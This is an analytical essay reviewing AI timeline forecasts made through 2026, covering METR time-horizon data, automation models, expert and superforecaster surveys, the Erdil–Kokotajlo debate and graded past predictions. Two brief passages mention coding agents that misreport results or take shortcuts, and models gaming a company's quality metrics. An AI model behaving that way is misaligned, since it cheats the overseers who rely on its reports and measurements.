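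The result depends heavily on the rate of compounding. If progress sped up by only 20% after each year's worth, the next year's worth would take six months and the one after that five, so twelve months would bring a little over two years' worth, which is fast but far from an explosion. METR's public data aren't enough to determine which rate is closer to the truth, because they are also consistent with a constant pace since late 2025. Cotra's projection is a good reason to take superintelligence in 2027 seriously, but it is too uncertain to make that the expected outcome. Mowshowitz also thinks some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

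METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes the deliberately conservative assumptions that AI never fully automates coding and never develops superhuman research taste. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is still late 2032, and in most runs research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

That model dates from February 2026, before the evidence from Anthropic, so its median might now be earlier. But it assumes that computing power keeps growing at its current rate, which is unlikely to last beyond about 2030. The result makes automated AI research within ten years look likely even without an intelligence explosion, though a sharp slowdown in chip production could delay it.

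### Experiments and research taste

If chips for experiments are scarce, the speed of recursive self-improvement depends on how well extra labour can make up for the shortage. Ryan Greenblatt's model makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With a thousand times as much labour and the same number of chips, progress would be about 45 times as fast. If instead researchers spent a quarter of every project waiting for experiments, and no amount of labour could shorten the wait, progress could never be more than four times as fast.

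Cotra estimates that Anthropic's algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before, which is compatible with there being a hard limit or not. Davidson still takes seriously the possibility that a hard limit might not show up until the company had almost reached it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for their experiments. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Greenblatt's formula gives a similar answer. If labour and computing power grow together, labour accounts for 55% of the extra progress, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

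The argument that Anthropic used extra computing power is based on the company's incentives, so it could be wrong about what the company did. If it is right, Davidson's case against the strongest versions of the chip objection is weaker, because Anthropic may have had more computing power as well as more labour. The acceleration would also be harder to repeat, since a company can copy AI researchers far more easily than it can get chips.

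Lifland thinks a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. This would help, but the company would presumably give up some of its most productive work, so the switch probably wouldn't remove the limit entirely.

In *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), research taste requires judging whether a gain in a small experiment will carry over to a large model, and whether it will then improve something people want, such as the quality of the model's work. AI can practise the first judgement by checking its predictions against large training runs. The second is harder to learn because people disagree about quality and models can game whatever measure a company chooses.

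In the AI Futures Model, AI's taste improves by about three standard deviations (a measure of how widely human researchers differ) for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If both kinds of judgement improve that quickly, ronbodkin's model gives TED-AI in June 2027. If judgement about real quality improves by only half a standard deviation, the date moves to February 2029. The half is a guess, but it shows that TED-AI could arrive less than two years later even if this objection is largely correct. The delay would be longer if AI could not learn such judgement without years of feedback from real workplaces.

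### Faster-than-exponential growth and what the models omit

Critics of the AI 2027 model objected most strongly to its assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total. The horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether AI starts with one-minute or one-day tasks, so the forecast depends largely on the shape of the curve and hardly at all on AI's current ability.

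The argument for the assumption is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, and the horizon will then have no upper limit. If that happens, the curve has to bend upwards at some point, but that could be in 2028 or in 2045.

In December 2025, switching to exponential growth moved Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. But when he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, exponential growth gave 2030. As long as the fast trend continues, forecasts for this decade no longer depend much on the growth assumption. The uplift method also depends on it less.

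The models also omit obstacles that nobody has identified yet. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. These seemed overconfident, so Halstead lowered the estimates to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his own dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. The models also leave out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production, which could make automation arrive sooner.

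The AI Futures Project describes its conversion from skill at AI research to general ability as very rough, so its date for TED-AI is less reliable than its date for an SAR. An SAR could fail at jobs for which it had no good training data, and how soon it could fix this might depend on how quickly it could get experience outside the company.

Halstead also mentions that alignment could become the bottleneck for an Automated Coder. A company can't hand over its coding to agents that misreport their results or take shortcuts, however skilled they are. If honesty and reliability improve more slowly than technical skill, coding uplift will grow more slowly than it has recently, and the Automated Coder will arrive later than the models predict.

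## What experts and forecasters now predict

Forecasts of general AI made in 2026 run from next year to about 2050. The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a spring survey. Many of the earliest come from people Dwarkesh Patel interviewed in November. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who formerly ran the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) features Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

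Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and the American public mostly the same questions in *The AI expectations gap*. Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* *Futures of Intelligence February 2026 Vol. IV* (2026) gives the forecast from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions.

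| Who | When asked | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | First "general AI" | July 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
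| Rob Wiblin | July 2026 | Fully automated AI research | "Imaginable" in 2027, "plausible" in 2028 |
| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% expect it |
| US adults | August 2026 | The same | 39% expect it |
| Benjamin Todd | October 2026 | AI does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans | Above 50% by 2035 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks (TED-AI) | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
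| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI much better than humans at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
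| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | The same | Around 20% |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The forecasts by Christiano and the AI Futures Project assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

Every forecast from August or earlier predates GPT-6 Astra, the solution of a Millennium Prize problem and METR's report on Anthropic. Todd's also predates METR's report. Most of the November forecasts give much shorter timelines, but they come from different people, so the table can't show how much the new evidence changed anyone's forecast.

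Two people gave forecasts both before and after the autumn. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and in November he and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project thought 2027 likely. Patel's forecast changed more. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and he now thinks it could plausibly arrive in 2027.

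### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. An earlier round, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), included 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. If the 2026 round had a similar mix, fewer than a quarter of its experts were computer scientists.

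Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year this would happen, assuming it does. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

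The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 50% by the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians from different questions don't combine exactly. The panel's typical expert seems to put the chance of AGI by the mid-2030s below 20%, while Todd puts it above 50%.

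The panel's wording probably makes its dates somewhat later. If a system met the definition in 2034 but most panelists disputed this until 2037, the correct answer would be 2037. Forecasts of what a panel will say are also easy to misreport as forecasts of the event. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the project, after critics found that it had misdescribed another such question.

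The panel's late dates are partly explained by its answers to a shorter-range question, which asked when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Both dates now look late, because the horizon was three hours in September 2026. At the recent pace measured by METR, it would reach eight hours in early 2027, and even at the older seven-month doubling time it would do so that summer.

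But the superforecasters' date for the eight-hour milestone was two years earlier than the experts', and their date for AGI was only three years earlier. If faster progress in software strongly affected their view of AGI, the gap for AGI should be much wider. The panel's late dates probably reflect doubt that skill at software will carry over to every other occupation, so more good results in software might not change those dates much.

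The median also leaves out a lot of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Few of them are likely to be confident that AGI will come around 2050.

The panel's views are changing slowly. In summer 2025, and again nine months later, the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Even if the autumn evidence has since made the experts' median forecast for AGI five years earlier, it would still be 2045.

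An older forecast suggests a larger shift among superforecasters. *Futures of Intelligence* reports that a panel of 43 gave a 12% chance of AGI by 2043 and 40% by 2070. The 2026 superforecasters gave roughly 40% (80% of one half) by 2047, 23 years earlier. The two panels may have defined AGI differently, which may account for some of the change.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

Sacher and colleagues published their two surveys in October. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults online in August. The respondents came from its volunteer panel, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the adult population. Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its own staff from every department and did not weight their answers. The researchers excluded "don't know" answers from the public survey, which made up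 12% to 21% of responses depending on the question. Staff were not offered that option but could skip questions.

Both groups saw eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and said when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. The question was about technical possibility, whether or not anyone used AI for the task. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, but not about what it will be able to do in 2030. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the share of the public expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%.

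A Nobel-level discovery is poor evidence of general AI, since a system could make one and still be unable to do most office jobs. The surveys also asked a more relevant question, which was how much of people's own work AI will be able to do by 2030. Over half of Anthropic's staff said at least 80%, compared with 5% of US workers. But the two groups have different jobs, so a programmer who answers 80% and a nurse who answers 20% could both be right.

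The staff may know more than the public, because they use the newest models every day and some see models before release. They also chose to work at a company whose value depends on AI improving quickly. According to Sacher and colleagues, 59% of the staff say AI cuts the time needed for suitable tasks to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Different experiences with AI today may therefore explain part of the disagreement about 2030.

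The groups reason about the consequences similarly. In both, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. When the researchers entered each person's answers into an economic model, the median US adult's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. Both rates are far above normal US growth, so the public's answers also imply a very large effect from AI.

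### Disagreement over definitions and over the world

Wording still has its largest effect in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the forecast for full automation of every occupation was 69 years later than the forecast for machines that outperform people at every task. The gap is smaller on Metaculus, where forecasters in February expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028 and "general AI" in July 2033. To count as "general AI", a system must, among other things, be able to assemble a model car from written instructions. Office work doesn't require that physical skill, so these forecasts suggest a somewhat earlier date than 2033 for AI that can do it.

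Definitions don't explain most of the spread in the table, since the harder milestones often don't have the later dates. A TED-AI has to beat top experts, while the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI only has to beat a 90th-percentile professional. Yet the AI Futures Project gives the TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, and the institute's experts put the easier milestone around 2050.

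The institute's extra conditions can't account for a gap of two decades. Suppose the first AI to meet its performance standard costs 100 times as much as human labour. If costs fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye found for fixed benchmark scores, the AI would meet the cost limit in about 14 months. If the panel took another three years to agree that AGI exists, the extra conditions would account for four or five years of the gap. Most of the rest is real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

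### Where Erdil and Kokotajlo part

The November debate is useful because Kokotajlo and Erdil both estimated the chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and both had the same public evidence, including METR's report. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Patel summarized Erdil's estimate as around 20%, and Erdil himself said 10% to 20% over the next three years.

Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. After that, he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, and to remove current weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of training data.

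Erdil mainly doubts the second step, which depends on what forecasters call a software-only singularity, in which AI research keeps accelerating itself through many factors of ten without more chips or real-world data. A company might then make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely, but doesn't call it impossible.

Suppose Kokotajlo and Erdil both saw an 80% chance that AI would automate AI research early enough to matter by 2029. If Kokotajlo gave a 70% chance of a huge acceleration afterwards and Erdil gave 20%, their overall probabilities of superintelligence would be 56% and 16%. This one step would put them 40 points apart, even though they agreed about when AI would automate research. Neither man stated these intermediate numbers, but the numbers are consistent with their overall forecasts.

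On the public evidence, Erdil's doubt about a sudden explosion seems reasonable, though METR's report does little to settle the question. Ten years of progress in six months would be 20 times the normal pace, and METR estimates that Anthropic is moving at about twice its earlier pace. Going from 2 times to 20 times would take more than three further doublings, and the feedback loop could weaken during any of them.

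That doubt is compatible with general AI within ten years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and if this includes physical work, he presumably expects AI to do most intellectual work earlier. Someone with his view could put the chance of general AI by the mid-2030s close to 50%.

For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo considers automated AI research that year barely more likely than not, so if 2027 ends without superintelligence, that will be only modest evidence against his views.

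### Why forecasts lengthened in 2025 and shortened in 2026

In October 2025, many people who follow AI closely were becoming less optimistic about how fast it would progress. Wiblin recalls that reasoning models had generalised less than people hoped, agents were too unreliable to use, and GPT-5 had disappointed the public, although its capabilities were exactly on trend. Patel's interviews had also persuaded many in the industry that AI needed continual learning or some other major advance before it could do significant jobs.

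Forecasters who had expected faster progress in 2025 had better reason to move their dates back. Greenblatt had seen reasons to expect a large jump that year, but it didn't come. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, although in July they raised the estimate to about 75%.

Claude Opus 4.5 made people more optimistic about AI progress within weeks. Programmers found that they could leave it to work on substantial projects, and Wiblin could see no progress on the supposed obstacles, such as continual learning, that would explain this. He thinks more computing power and reinforcement learning made each step more reliable, until delegating a well-specified task became faster than doing it. Opinion seems to have changed much more abruptly than the models did, because the Epoch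 Capabilities Index had been rising two to three times as fast since September 2024 as it had before, including during the months of pessimism.

In his July review, Wiblin counts five developments as reasons to expect AGI sooner:

- Useful agents arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed.
- AI revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing at a rate that would multiply it eightfold in a year.
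- Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its work.
- Claude Mythos Preview put Anthropic about three months ahead of its earlier trend.
- Long reasoning turned out to be cheaper than he had feared. Redwood Research found that completing METR's tasks with AI still cost about 3% of what a person would charge, even as the tasks got longer.

AI remained bad at messy work, which pointed the other way. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put a model called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food and once bought 120 eggs that the café couldn't cook. After two months, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. Many cafés run by people also fail, so the loss alone is weak evidence. The mistakes are stronger evidence because a competent manager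 would rarely make them.

On balance, Wiblin's timeline shortened by about a year. In January he would have been shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027, but by July he could imagine it happening.

Two of his more cautious judgements became outdated in the autumn. He thought Anthropic's progress had returned to its old rate after Mythos, though he had only one later model to judge from. METR's report has since made that view much less plausible. He was also slightly surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics, and a few months later it solved a Millennium Prize problem. If he made his forecast again now, he would probably move his dates earlier again.

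### Why long timelines remain possible

Wiblin also lists four uncertainties that could still delay AGI until the mid-2030s or later. The autumn evidence reduces some of them more than others.

Nobody knows which skills AI needs before it can take over AI research. It might need the insight of the best researchers, or millions of fast copies that are only adequate at parts of the job might be enough. METR's report leaves both possibilities open.

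Current models may also lack abilities that existing methods are bad at teaching, such as learning from a few examples, coping with very unfamiliar situations and having original insights. The results in mathematics suggest that persistence and wide knowledge can replace much of the need for insight, but those results are much less relevant to whether models can learn a new job from a few corrections.

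A third uncertainty is how far skill at verifiable tasks carries over to messy work. If little carries over, AI could become a superhuman programmer but remain a mediocre café manager. Wiblin points out that nobody has a common scale for the two kinds of work, so researchers can't tell whether the gap in AI's performance between them is closing. This uncertainty seems the most serious of the four for the forecast of *general* AI, because the autumn's most impressive results came from mathematics and AI research.

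Finally, automating AI research might not speed it up much. A researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year during a PhD a decade ago now takes an afternoon, yet the field has kept moving at about the same pace because problems have got harder and experiments still need chips. Wiblin thinks full automation might only double the pace of research, or might raise it 10- or 20-fold.

If automated research only doubled the pace of AI progress from 2028 on, the eight years to 2036 would still bring 16 years of progress at the old rate. A chip shortage after 2030 could cancel much of that gain, so a forecaster can expect automated research soon and still predict general AI in the late 2030s.

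## How earlier AI forecasts turned out

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Alan Turing had earlier guessed that by 2000 a computer would pass his conversation test about 30% of the time. Both were wrong, as was everyone else who predicted human-level AI by a date that has already passed.

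Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts often disagreed by fifty years. About a third of the experts put it 16 to 25 years away, and so did 39% of the non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A common explanation is that a date twenty years off makes a researcher's work seem relevant but is too distant for a wrong prediction to embarrass them during their career. Another theory, that people expect AI just before the end of their own lives, didn't fit the data.

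Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to be bad at predicting when human-level AI would arrive. People become good at judgements when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. People who predict a date for human-level AI have only found out that they were wrong, when the date passed without it.

A forecast of AGI by a given year can't come true until AGI exists, so until then every expired forecast will be a failure. The record is also biased because, as the research institute MIRI has pointed out, people who think AI is near are more likely to publish a date. The old failures are a good reason to distrust a confident date, but they are weak evidence about whether AI is close now. If forecasters still tend to predict AI in about twenty years, that also counts against some of today's later dates, such as the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's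 panels of experts and superforecasters, which were 24 and 21 years away.

Researchers have done better on narrower questions. In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the predictions after ChatGPT came out and concluded that they had been about right overall.

### Todd's review of the past 18 months

Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most of the recent forecasts about AI predicted slower progress than occurred. He scored forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself. Several of the questions come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025.

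| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public | 53% by the end of 2025 |
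| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: median around 2054 | September 2026 |
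| Large effects on GDP or employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a maths problem by December 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted it, and Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He thinks his forecast of a six-hour time horizon is on track, but METR's figure was still about three hours in September, so it would have to double again in under four months.

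Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected benchmark scores to rise by about the same number of points each year. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every year, it reaches 32% after four years, but someone who expects it to gain two points a year will predict 10%.

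Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, and probably made both mistakes to a greater degree. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, where assuming that next year will resemble this one often works. That assumption works poorly for revenue that triples every year. But superforecasters don't always predict slower progress than experts do. This spring they expected AI to reliably do eight-hour software tasks two years earlier than the experts did.

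People who followed AI closely had forecast FrontierMath scores much more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals with short timelines, taken around the start of 2025. Their median forecast for the end of that year was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. So an impossible question doesn't explain the panel's low forecasts, which were made months later for a date a year further off.

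The same group predicted a top score of 60% on OSWorld, a test of computer use, but the best agent reached 72.6%. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, where they predicted 88% and the actual score was 81%. These mixed benchmark results for 2025 don't fit Todd's view that almost everyone underestimates the speed of AI progress. Much bigger surprises came in 2026.

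### How AI 2027 compares with events

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it made specific predictions for each part of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that progress that year ran at 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to 75%, but this overall figure combines very uneven results.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The worst benchmark result was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%.

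The overall figure is 58% to 66% if the predictions are grouped by category and 75% if they are averaged individually. The median is 84%. Time horizons were at 104% of the pace expected under the team's model, but at 66% of the pace in the team's published graph, which contained an error.

Lifland and colleagues published a third grading in August, which put the pace at 70% to 90%. They dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the improvement may come from leaving out bad misses. They also found that the scenario was wrong about China, which has not merged its AI projects into one national effort. The biggest numerical error was on public opinion, where the poll they chose showed no increase in concern about AI.

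Kokotajlo also uses the grade to make a forecast. If events keep moving at 75% of the scenario's speed, an Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. This assumes that the later parts of the scenario are as accurate as the early ones, which is what people dispute. Someone who expected ordinary growth in benchmarks and revenue, and no intelligence explosion, could have made similar predictions for 2025. The scenario's distinctive claim is that AI research then starts to accelerate itself. METR's report on Anthropic is the first good evidence on that claim, and it surprised the scenario's authors by showing more acceleration than their newer model predicted.

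Kokotajlo also wrote an earlier forecast in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which told the story of the coming half-decade year by year. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that someone who missed the date could mistake it for a slightly garbled but reasonable history. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, and people noticed the essay partly because it had turned out well. Even so, few people wrote anything comparable in 2021.

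### Cotra's model based on biological comparisons

The most influential forecast of the early 2020s was Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report, from 2020. It worked in three steps.

1. Estimate how many calculations it would take to train an AGI. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, or "anchors". One was the computing done by a human brain. An extreme one was the computing done by every animal brain in the history of evolution, about 10⁴⁵ calculations.
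2. Estimate how fast effective compute would grow, counting both additional computing power and better algorithms.
3. Work out when the second number would reach the first, and take a weighted average over the anchors.

The Bio Anchors report forecast transformative AI in the 2050s. Critics mostly attacked its anchors, which did look strange, but Astral Codex Ten found that they hardly mattered. The highest and lowest anchors cancelled out, and using only the most plausible one barely changed the result.

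The growth rate mattered far more. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and chip prices. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she expected. She had said this was the part she had researched least.

Her main source was a study of one image-recognition task, in which the computing power needed to match a 2012 result halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She adjusted this rate downwards because she expected researchers to make faster progress on a narrow task with a clear score than on something as broad as AGI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on old, easy ones, so the adjustment went in the wrong direction.

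The table shows how long it takes effective compute to grow a trillionfold, roughly the range the anchors covered. It simplifies the model and won't reproduce Cotra's date.

| Assumption about algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 30% a year | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| The 68% in her source | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Measured growth, including faster growth in computing power | 10.7-fold | 12 |

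With the measured growth rates, Davidson's later version of the model gives AGI in 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the method was sound except for one wrong number. That may be right, but so far only the growth rate estimate has been proved wrong. The forecast of AGI in the 2050s looks wrong because most forecasters now expect AGI sooner, and they could be mistaken too.

The model was also overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as forecasters now typically expect. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety group Apollo Research, had warned that it used single fixed numbers for important quantities. If Cotra had let algorithmic progress range from 30% to 200% a year, the same model would have shown a real chance of AGI around 2030.

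A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had settled Cotra's forecast in advance, because a date in the 2050s sounded respectable in 2020. The commenter argued that if she had estimated faster algorithmic progress, she would have made some other estimate slower. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom to choose because she used the only suitable study. The commenter answered that when she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes, none of which was simply faster algorithms, so she had other ways to reach an earlier date. Neither can prove the point, but bias can push dates later as well as earlier.

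### Two revisions in early 2026

Cotra had a much better record by the end of 2025, when she came third out of the 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the best AI would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. The longest time horizon when she made the prediction was about five hours.

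Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative, and she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. Like Todd, she had used roughly the growth rate of 2019 to 2025 and added a little in case the recent, faster rate continued.

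GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours in September matched the top of her January range with more than three months of the year left. At the recent pace measured by METR, horizons would reach 80 or 90 hours by the end of December, so her correction may prove slightly too high. Her other January forecast has held up better. She gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026, which some other forecasters thought was high, and it hasn't happened.

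Andrej Karpathy's revision was larger. He based his October 2025 forecast of another decade on 15 years of watching how other people's predictions turned out. In *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), he said he thought the remaining problems were solvable but hard, and that on average it "just feels like a decade" to him. By February 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he was saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". His own work had gone from 80% manual coding in November to 80% agents in December.

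Karpathy was talking about two different things, although his remarks are often treated as a ten-year forecast that failed in two months. As Willison (2025) noticed at the time, by "agent" he meant something like an employee or intern that a company would hire. A coding agent that needs close supervision falls well short of that. Even after changing his mind, Karpathy complained that agents build on wrong assumptions without checking and write 1,000 lines where 100 would do, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). His ten-year forecast could still be right for an AI employee that learns on the job.

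He was wrong, though, about how soon agents would become useful for coding. Despite his experience in the field, he didn't foresee it even two months ahead. His error is what we would expect if small gains in reliability make long tasks feasible quite suddenly, and it means that an expert who finds today's agents useless has weak grounds for saying they will be useless next year.

### From one-year forecasts to ten-year forecasts

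These scores are all for forecasts of a year or two, while the claim about general AI covers ten. In the 2025 survey, some respondents expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, and others expected this later. The two groups forecast 2025 about equally well, with the later group very slightly ahead. Accuracy over one year therefore gave almost no reason to prefer either group's long-range dates. The comparison would be more useful with more real sceptics, since 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040.

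The number of questions also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. AI progressed faster than expected on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the open maths problems, probably because reinforcement learning worked very well on checkable problems. If a forecaster misses ten questions and the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the ten misses contain about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

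Errors in growth rates also compound. Many people in the survey expected AI revenue to grow two- or threefold in 2025, but it grew about 4.8-fold. A forecast of threefold growth was therefore too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year, and if the same error continued for ten years, it would be too low by a factor of about 110. Growth rarely stays constant for that long, so the error could also shrink or reverse. A forecaster who has the right rate for 2026 still has to guess when a shortage of chips or money will slow growth.

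Forecasts of AI's effects have a more mixed record than forecasts of its abilities. The survey's respondents expected the three leading companies to earn $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the companies earned $30.4 billion. But respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. In an earlier Metaculus tournament, according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and somewhat overestimated economic indicators.

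Sam Altman of OpenAI has admitted to an error of this second kind. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, he thought AI would quickly upend the software industry. In Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he says companies and people change more slowly than he expected, and that he still handles his email by copying and pasting, although his own company makes an agent that could do it. His error doesn't count directly against forecasts of general AI, which are about ability rather than adoption. But a forecaster who infers ability from benchmarks could make a similar mistake by overlooking whatever keeps a high-scoring model from doing a whole job.

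### Forecasters with a stake

Company leaders need investors to believe that powerful AI is near. Investors gain from the same belief, as do company staff, who often own shares. Many independent forecasters also know each other well. Understanding AI describes a conference in Berkeley where many of the guests expected AGI soon, few thought AI was useless, and Kokotajlo ran a role-playing exercise. If twenty people at such a conference give similar dates, they may have influenced each other, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than twenty independent forecasts.

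The record of famous AI predictions is a reason to discount new ones somewhat. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, and only one came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year, and Altman's that agents would join the workforce. These five were chosen because they drew attention, so they aren't a fair sample, and a prediction that comes true a year late still counts as a miss.

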